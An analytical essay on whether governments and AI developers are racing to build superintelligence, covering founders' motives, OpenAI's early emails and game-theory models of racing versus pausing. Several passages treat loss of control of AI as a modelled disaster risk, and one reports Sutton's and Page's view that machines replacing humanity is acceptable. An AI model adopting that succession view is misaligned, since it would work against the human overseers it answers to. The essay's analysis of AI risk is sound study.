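In its Genesis Mission announcements, the Department of Energy seems to use "super intelligence" to mean little more than AI for science. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve awards worth $159 million and uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout. The funded projects include simulating a fusion device, expanding a database of RNA structures, managing geothermal reservoirs and running particle accelerators. The awards average $13 million, which is normal for a large scientific project but would not cover the final training run of a leading model. *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) applies the label to education too, promising an "SI-ready" workforce.

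In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that rivals could easily see such a project by satellite and would try to sabotage it. They also object that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals.

The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which would be about $120 billion in today's economy of roughly $30 trillion. The Genesis Mission's entire $5 billion is about a twenty-fourth of that. Defence contracts are smaller still. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum total, $800 million, is less than 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending this year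 of about six times the Manhattan Project's share of the economy, though some of it pays for ordinary cloud computing.

American policy helps these companies more than American spending does. The government's 2025 action plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and the Trump administration has promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers". Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence, but their bill has not become law.

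China's government has put more emphasis on using AI than on making it as intelligent as possible. In August 2025, its State Council issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The guidelines set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet both targets with systems much less capable than a human expert.

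Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that human-level AI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate aim. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from humans, then acts on its own, and finally improves itself. Alibaba had already promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. Wu had a commercial reason to make the speech, since Alibaba rents out computing power and belief in superintelligence increases demand for it. Still, the speech is evidence of what a large Chinese company wants, though not of government policy.

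### Is any government pursuing superintelligence?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. A state that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would keep its researchers at home and its models secret. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026, quoting the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes that regulation would let China win.

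Alternatively, a government may not need its own project while investors are paying for several. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the leading companies' efforts to be "AI Manhattan Projects" already. If the US government wants America to have superintelligence first, its cheapest policy is to leave the companies alone, help them get electricity and chips, and buy what they make, which is roughly what it does. China's government could likewise leave the risks to Alibaba and its competitors and take control later. Public documents would look much the same whether officials wanted superintelligence or only a profitable industry.

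Governments could also run secret programmes, but a very large one would be hard to hide. It would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and as much electricity as a city, and foreign intelligence agencies watch for both. A government could more easily hide a classified project inside a company that already has the data centres.

The first reading fits the spending and the chip sales better. The public evidence shows that the American government supports companies whose stated goal is superintelligence, while the Chinese government mainly wants AI to be widely used and tolerates companies whose stated goal is superintelligence. That evidence does not show that either government has decided to build superintelligence itself.

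That could change quickly, because governments' strongest motive depends on what they believe about their rivals. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced the United States is racing. A frightened government could also rescue a developer whose investors had lost confidence. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If the United States spent the same share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project, it could pay the computing bills of three such companies.

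## What moves the people who build it?

Companies and governments act through people, whose reasons can be quite different from their employer's. A researcher at a company that needs revenue may work there because she loves the problem, hopes AI will cure her father's illness, or wants the salary. Founders' reasons matter most, because founders decide whether the company exists at all and may keep most of the votes, as at Anthropic, while an engineer who refuses to take part can be replaced.

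### What founders told the public and each other

In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit without needing to make money. Its founders thought AI could eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task. They wanted there to be a leading laboratory, once that was within reach, that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

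*OpenAI Email Archives* collects private emails between OpenAI's founders that became public after one of them, Elon Musk, sued the company. In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. He also suggested that the technology should belong to the world, but that the researchers should be paid like the staff of a successful start-up.

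The emails also show Musk telling Altman, three days before the founders published their public statement, that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Musk's draft admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", but the published version mentions only that the work is difficult. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make his staff large counteroffers, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The statement also promised that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote privately that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment.

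So a founding statement is partly a way to recruit researchers. It may still be sincere, but it is better evidence of what the founders thought would attract recruits than of what the founders themselves wanted.

Sutskever later left OpenAI. In June 2024 he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Fortune, 2024). The company promises "one goal and one product", with no product cycles to distract its staff. Most commercial demand for AI comes from customers who would be content with AI that isn't superhuman. The founders plan to do without these customers, which suggests that they want superintelligence itself. They also promise to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but don't say what they would do if safety fell behind.

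### Curiosity and the hope of cures

The best evidence of scientific curiosity is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", as the New Yorker reported that year. This is more convincing than a noble motive would be, because people have little reason to invent a motive that makes them look irresponsible. Curiosity also gives researchers no reason to stop at human level, since the most interesting questions may start there.

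Other researchers hope to cure disease and end poverty. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who expects AI to cure terrible diseases, lengthen lives and find new sources of energy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that AI might defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. Hassabis has acted on this hope by helping to build an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But that system is a narrow tool, which shows that some of the medical benefits don't require superhuman AI.

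Anyone who thinks that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and that more time would make it noticeably safer, should be willing to delay it, even though the hope of cures seems to be a reason to build it quickly. About 60 million people die each year. Even if superhuman AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would still save lives on average if the delay reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75 per cent of eight billion people is also 60 million.

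### Pay, status and control

OpenAI's first researchers gave up a lot of money to join. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, according to an email from his co-founder Greg Brockman. The founding team got $275,000 each, plus Y Combinator stock worth about $260,000 by Brockman's figures. So Zaremba gave up at least $700,000 in his first year, if Facebook's offer was firm. People who cared mainly about pay would probably have gone elsewhere.

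Not everyone accepted a pay cut. Brockman wrote in 2016 that Andrew Tulloch, who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to joining OpenAI but worried about the loss of income. Tulloch stayed at Facebook for years. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta (formerly Facebook) had offered him up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch declined at first but joined Meta that October. People offered this much can hardly need it to live comfortably, but they may still want it as a measure of status or to give away, as Anthropic's staff have done on a large scale.

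Money became more important to OpenAI's founders once they discussed turning the lab into a business. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman wrote in his private notes that month, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In 2026 he testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). He also testified that his financial interests still come second to OpenAI's mission (*Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*).

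Private notes are better evidence than testimony from a man defending his fortune, but they don't prove that money came first. Someone can want both a billion dollars and a good future for humanity, and the two conflict only when he has to choose between them. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, so the court did not settle whether money came first.

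The founders also argued about control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the new company, though he said his control would soon shrink. Sutskever and Brockman replied that this could leave him with absolute power over AGI, even though they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing. Altman later testified that Musk attacked OpenAI out of jealousy (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Rivals' accounts of each other's motives are unreliable, but the 2017 emails are harder to dismiss because Sutskever and Brockman were writing to people they still hoped to work with.

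### Welcoming machine successors

Nearly all of these people say they want AI to serve humanity. A few think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for machines to replace us. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect it: humanity has no common government that could decide otherwise, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. The first and third reasons assume that nobody will be both willing and able to stop development. Even if all four are right, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton also thinks it would be good, because he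 sees AI as humanity's offspring.

Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly held a similar view. According to a New York Times account that a reader quotes in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Page told Musk at a party that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". Musk has said that OpenAI exists because of this disagreement.

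Altman has publicly rejected replacement, writing in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them" (Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). Few builders seem to share Sutton's view, but those who do are unusually hard to deter, because evidence that humans would lose control of AI gives them little reason to stop.

### If we don't, someone worse will

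Altman's first email to Musk contains the beginning of an argument that founders have used ever since:

1. Someone will build superhuman AI whether or not we do.
2. We would build it more safely than they would.
3. So we should build it.

Anthropic makes the same case in a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes. The company calls its existence "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Like the fear of a foreign rival, this argument can persuade people to build superhuman AI even if they would prefer that nobody did.

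The first premise was weaker in 2015 than it is now, because DeepMind had few serious competitors. OpenAI's founders strengthened it by adding one. Former OpenAI executives then founded Anthropic, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Musk started a competitor of his own. Each new company gave the next founder more reason to think that someone would build superhuman AI anyway. The premise is also vague about timing. If others would succeed in 2045 without a new company but in 2035 with it, its founders' choice makes a difference, because the world has ten fewer years to prepare.

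Most founders can believe the second premise about themselves. Musk feared Hassabis, and Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk, but they can't all have been the safest choice. A founder's intentions may also change under pressure. The writer Andy Matuschak (Matuschak, in *Anthropic*) finds Anthropic's case unpersuasive because it doesn't discuss the large incentives that its founders, funders and staff will have to speed up. OpenAI's history supports his worry. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Most employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days.

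Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still make the world more dangerous by joining them. Suppose that five developers are equally likely to build superhuman AI first, and that whichever does so has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If a sixth joins with the same chance of being first but only a 10 per cent risk of disaster, the overall risk falls from 20 to 18.3 per cent. But if the extra competition makes all six hurry and raises each one's risk by two percentage points, the overall risk rises to 20.3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that when a careful company has many rivals, its effect on their safety matters more than its own lower risk.

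Defenders of Anthropic reply that this effect can be good. Dubach, a commentator, sets out the case that a leading company can publish its safety practices, hire the best safety researchers and influence policy, and that rivals copy what works. If the sixth developer's example reduced each rival's risk by three points, and nobody hurried, the overall risk would fall to 15.8 per cent. There is some evidence of copying. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that ties its precautions to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But a policy is much easier to copy than a delay, and nobody has measured whether the copying outweighs the extra pressure.

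An employee faces a different version of the argument. If an equally good engineer would otherwise take the job, her joining does little harm but also little good. Joining makes AI safer only if she is more careful than the person she displaces and has enough influence for her care to matter. That may be true of a head of safety, but it is less likely for one of several thousand engineers.

Some philosophers would reject the argument even if joining did make the world safer. In an example by Bernard Williams, a chemist called George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them, and he knows that if he declines, a keener chemist will take it. Williams objects that calculating the consequences leaves out the fact that George himself would be doing work he thinks is wrong. Someone who agrees with Williams may refuse to build superhuman AI even if they expect others to build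 it.

### Is inevitability a sales story?

Some critics think the first premise is mainly a way to raise money and gain authority. Belsunces Gonçalves defines "deep hype" as promises of a transformed civilisation that are too distant and vague to check now. On this account, such promises keep investors interested for longer than ordinary hype would. The paper's examples include the $40 billion OpenAI raised in April 2025, and reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could earn at least $100 billion in profit.

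O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the process the "manufacture of inevitability". He argues that forecasts of AGI in five to twenty years put it close enough to justify investment but far enough away to postpone accountability. He adds that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves look like the only people who can prevent it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

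O'Sullivan concludes that the builders' real aim is profit. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, is just as hostile to them but thinks they believe what they say. Torres says they are driven by fantasies of uploading their minds and colonising space, and objects above all that they are building something so dangerous without asking for anyone's consent. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, also thinks the belief is sincere and makes people careless about the harm they do along the way.

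Salesmanship explains the promises better than the warnings. If talk of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic's stock-market filing should have contained plenty of it, but Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Amodei was much blunter in a January 2026 essay, where he called the coming transition "turbulent and inevitable" (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)) and said AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain (Futurism). Such warnings may still win him influence over governments, as O'Sullivan argues.

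Private statements are a less independent test of sincerity than they seem. When Altman told Musk in private that AI was unstoppable, he was also asking a rich man for help. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk that within three years robots should be "completely solved" and AI should prove a long-standing theorem. He may well have believed it, but the same email discussed how to raise more money. (AI has since proved such theorems, though not by 2020, and robotics is still unsolved.) People also tend to believe what suits them, so a founder can sincerely hold a belief because it is profitable.

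Better evidence comes from what people do when their stated beliefs conflict with their interests. A founder who builds only because others will should support an enforceable rule that stops everyone, including his own company. One who mainly wants profit or power would oppose the rule, or try to write it so that only his rivals have to stop. In 2026, chief executives and employees called for a slower pace, which is some evidence of sincerity, but asking for a rule is far easier than accepting one that makes your shares worthless.

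## Does competition make building rational even for those who fear it?

Founders and officials who fear superhuman AI often justify building it by saying that someone worse would carry on if they stopped. Whether this is a good reason depends on what they would gain by racing and what their rivals would do if they paused. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, is one way to work this out.

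### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race towards superhuman AI. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. Promises don't solve it, because each developer gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other will keep its own.

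Now suppose that racing alone pays only 2, because a developer that rushes may lose control of what it builds.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still races if B races, but now prefers to pause if B pauses. Game theorists call this a trust game or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for a rabbit if they doubt each other. It has two Nash equilibria, outcomes where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both developers pause, and in the other, both race.

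Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, A's expected payoff is 3q from pausing and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so A should pause if q is more than one half.

A prisoner's dilemma and a trust game can both produce a race that neither developer wants, so a race doesn't show which game the developers are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that people can be racing even when going fast isn't clearly in their own interest. The difference matters because developers in a prisoner's dilemma need a rule with penalties to stop racing, while developers in a trust game need only good evidence that the others will pause.

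### How much safety do racing teams give up?

A racing developer also has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

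A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ = 1, the most capable team taking full precautions can only tie with the least capable team taking none.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues consider this fairly realistic, because a laboratory may know its resources without knowing how hard the problem is. If a team reduces its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now less safe, so its expected loss is ε/n. The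 gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
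| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both increase the danger. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When capabilities are public, the leading team has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would then be its chance of a good outcome. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent, even though the most capable team wins.

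Extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

The race also harms the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. When μ and e are both 1, the payoff is 0.04 for each of five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. If all five took full precautions, each would expect 0.2.

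These percentages are not forecasts. No team in the model can decline to compete, and no team thinks a disaster is worse than a hated rival's success. People who expect a disaster to kill them and their families would probably accept much less risk than these teams do.

### When does racing alone pay?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries developing AGI would face a prisoner's dilemma and when they would face a trust game. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

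The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country imposes a loss c on both, which represents accidents, misuse and war.

Let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. At the baseline pace, each country expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, minus c. It therefore gains 16, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) in general, from its better chance of being first, and loses c.

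| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

Here c is an average loss, so c = 30 could represent a 10 per cent chance of losing 300. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 16, and a trust game, in which cooperation can survive, if it is more than 16.

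In this model, a country does better by accelerating if its rival does, however large c is. One accelerating country is enough to impose the whole cost, so the other can't reduce the danger by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the countries' choices could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

In this model, countries choose how quickly and carefully to build AGI, but they cannot choose not to build it, so somebody builds it even if they cooperate perfectly.

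### How bad would loss of control have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the danger depends on which state wins, so a state can reduce it by pausing alone. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the advantage of building superintelligence first. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. A state that pauses and still wins is certain to keep control, while one that races and wins keeps it with probability s. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, drawing on surveys of AI researchers.

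If both states make the same choice, a given state wins with probability P. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning rise by a factor of e^B, where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718), B = (1 − s)/σ and σ measures technological uncertainty. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5. If the two states are equally capable, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent.

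Suppose the rival pauses. Racing raises a state's chance of winning from P to a higher probability P_R, which gains it W(P_R − P). But if it wins, it loses control with probability 1 − s and gets −C instead of 1. The expected cost of this is P_R(1 − s)(1 + C). Pausing is at least as good as racing if the cost is at least as large as the gain:

P_R(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W(P_R − P)

Dividing both sides by P_R(1 − s) and using P/P_R = P + (1 − P)e^(−B) gives the cost at which a state will match its rival's pause:

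C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1

With W = 1 and P = 0.5, a state gains about 0.32 by racing and loses about 0.12 × (1 + C), so the gain and loss are equal when C is about 1.6.

Pausing is much less attractive if the rival races. When both states race, the chance of losing control is 15 per cent whoever wins. A state that pauses alone reduces that chance only to 12 per cent, because its rival still wins 82 per cent of the time. The pausing state's own chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent.

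To find the cost at which a state would pause anyway, compare what a win is worth in each case. If both states race, winning instead of losing is worth sW, because both are equally likely to lose control. If only the rival races, a win by the pausing state also prevents a possible loss of control, so it is worth sW + (1 − s)(1 + C). The pausing state wins with a lower probability P_S, so it should pause if:

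P_S[sW + (1 − s)(1 + C)] ≥ PsW

Since P/P_S = P + (1 − P)e^B, this becomes:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1

With the same numbers, C must be at least about 8.9.

For two equally capable states, there are therefore three ranges of C. Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does what it expects the other to do, which is the trust game. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races, so neither needs a treaty or trust. The table shows how these thresholds change with the assumptions. The last two rows are variations on the model in which racing is less dangerous but the speed advantage stays at B = 1.5.

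| Assumptions | C needed to match a pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk, same speed advantage | 6.8 | 32 |
| 1% risk, same speed advantage | 38 | 171 |

When W = 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so C = 8.9 means that the drop from a safe loss to losing control is 8.9 times the gain from a safe loss to a safe win. A government that considered human extinction a hundred times worse than coming second would pause alone if it believed the 15 per cent figure, but not if it believed 1 per cent. So competition only sometimes makes it rational for those who fear superintelligence to build it. It does when they think the risk is fairly small, don't consider disaster much worse than defeat, or expect their rivals to race anyway.

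A state with a clear lead has less reason to race. Suppose one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. This leader will pause alone if C is at least about 1. The weaker state will also pause only if C is at least 3.7, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. Between these values, the leader pauses and the weaker state races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.7 both pause, and the weaker state doesn't need to trust the leader because it can see that pausing is in the leader's interest.

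Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see C, the harm from losing control, as high. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Public concern has grown, but it is less clear that the governments with the most influence over AI now see losing control as more harmful than they did before.

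### Does the fear of losing rule out an agreement?

Sceptics of a treaty usually stress the danger of coming second. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might never catch up, so either side would be strongly tempted to break an agreement. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that people who fear AGI see building it as the same act as using it. A country that had kept to the agreement would have nothing to retaliate with.

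*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and replies with a simple model. If neither country builds superintelligence, each gets 0. A country that builds it alone loses control with probability p and suffers harm D, and otherwise gains G. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − p)G − pD. This is less than 0 if p is greater than G/(G + D), and a mutual pause is then stable because neither country gains by breaking it. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause is stable at any risk above 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Ash had suggested that the risk would have to be well over 50 per cent, but this is true only if disaster is less bad than winning is good.

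The formula leaves out the harm of coming second, because a country can't come second if its rival never builds. That harm matters only when a country expects its rival to race. Fear of losing therefore makes trust harder to establish, but it cannot turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a larger winner's advantage makes a mutual pause less stable. The results differ because a pause means something different in each model. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one of the two states still builds superintelligence, so a state that pauses can lose. In the essay's model, nobody builds it. Unlike an agreement to build carefully, an agreement not to build removes the prize for as long as both countries comply. But the countries also give up all the benefits of superintelligence, which will seem a great loss to people who expect cures and wealth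 from it. One reader of the essay objects that for an individual leader, building quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind support for a race to superintelligence make the race too dangerous to be worth entering, unless a state expects its rival to race. Those assumptions are that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage (whether it would be decisive is disputed), and that states are rational and care most about survival. A superintelligence that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. A rival that foresaw its own defeat might attack before the project was finished. Even a successful project would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

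They illustrate this with a trust game in which each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints these last two payoffs in the opposite order to the usual one, but their text makes the meaning clear.) A state should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do so. Inspections to verify an agreement could therefore provide enough confidence even if they were far from perfect. This conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 10, which is only illustrative. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 3, as in the earlier table, a state would need to think its rival more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate.

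Another of their examples shows why confidence matters. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it should build. But an agreement that reduced the chance of China building to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

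Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That distinction is less clear now that companies whose stated goal is superintelligence also use their data centres to serve ordinary customers.

### What if rivals can respond to each other?

In the models so far, each player chooses once. Real developers can watch each other and change course, so a player that breaks an agreement may lose its rival's cooperation. Abraham and colleagues add this to their model by having the countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives. In one strategy, called a "grim trigger", each country keeps to the baseline pace until the other accelerates, then accelerates permanently.

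With c = 10, the countries faced a prisoner's dilemma when they chose only once, because a country that accelerated gained 16 and lost 10. Now suppose that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and that until it arrives a country earns the same income at either pace. A country that breaks the agreement leads for only one round before its rival catches up, so its expected gain is 10 per cent of 16, or 1.6. Its loss is still the full 10, so it does better to cooperate. If AGI had a 70 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the expected gain would be 11.2 and cooperation would fail. In this example, an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI seems closer.

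Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier if, before AGI arrives, cautious development pays better than acceleration. For AI companies, acceleration may pay better, since a developer that improves its models faster can usually sell more.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment and respond to each other's changes. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than AI advances when companies develop it at full speed. Whenever the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves at full speed and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the outcome depends on two cutoffs, (1 −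 g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Suppose α is 30 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent, and safety advances half as fast as AI can. The cutoffs are then 5 and 15 per cent a year. If the annual rate of disaster is below 5 per cent, the companies race. Between 5 and 15 per cent, it is stable for both to race and also for both to keep pace with safety research. Above 15 per cent, it is no longer stable for both always to race, because a company can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

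Below the lower cutoff, both companies earn more by racing than they would if both slowed down, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. They would want to keep racing even if everyone else wanted them to stop. This is partly because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the companies only their profits. If the companies also cared about the harm to others, cooperation would be easier. Faster safety research would help too, because it lowers both cutoffs.

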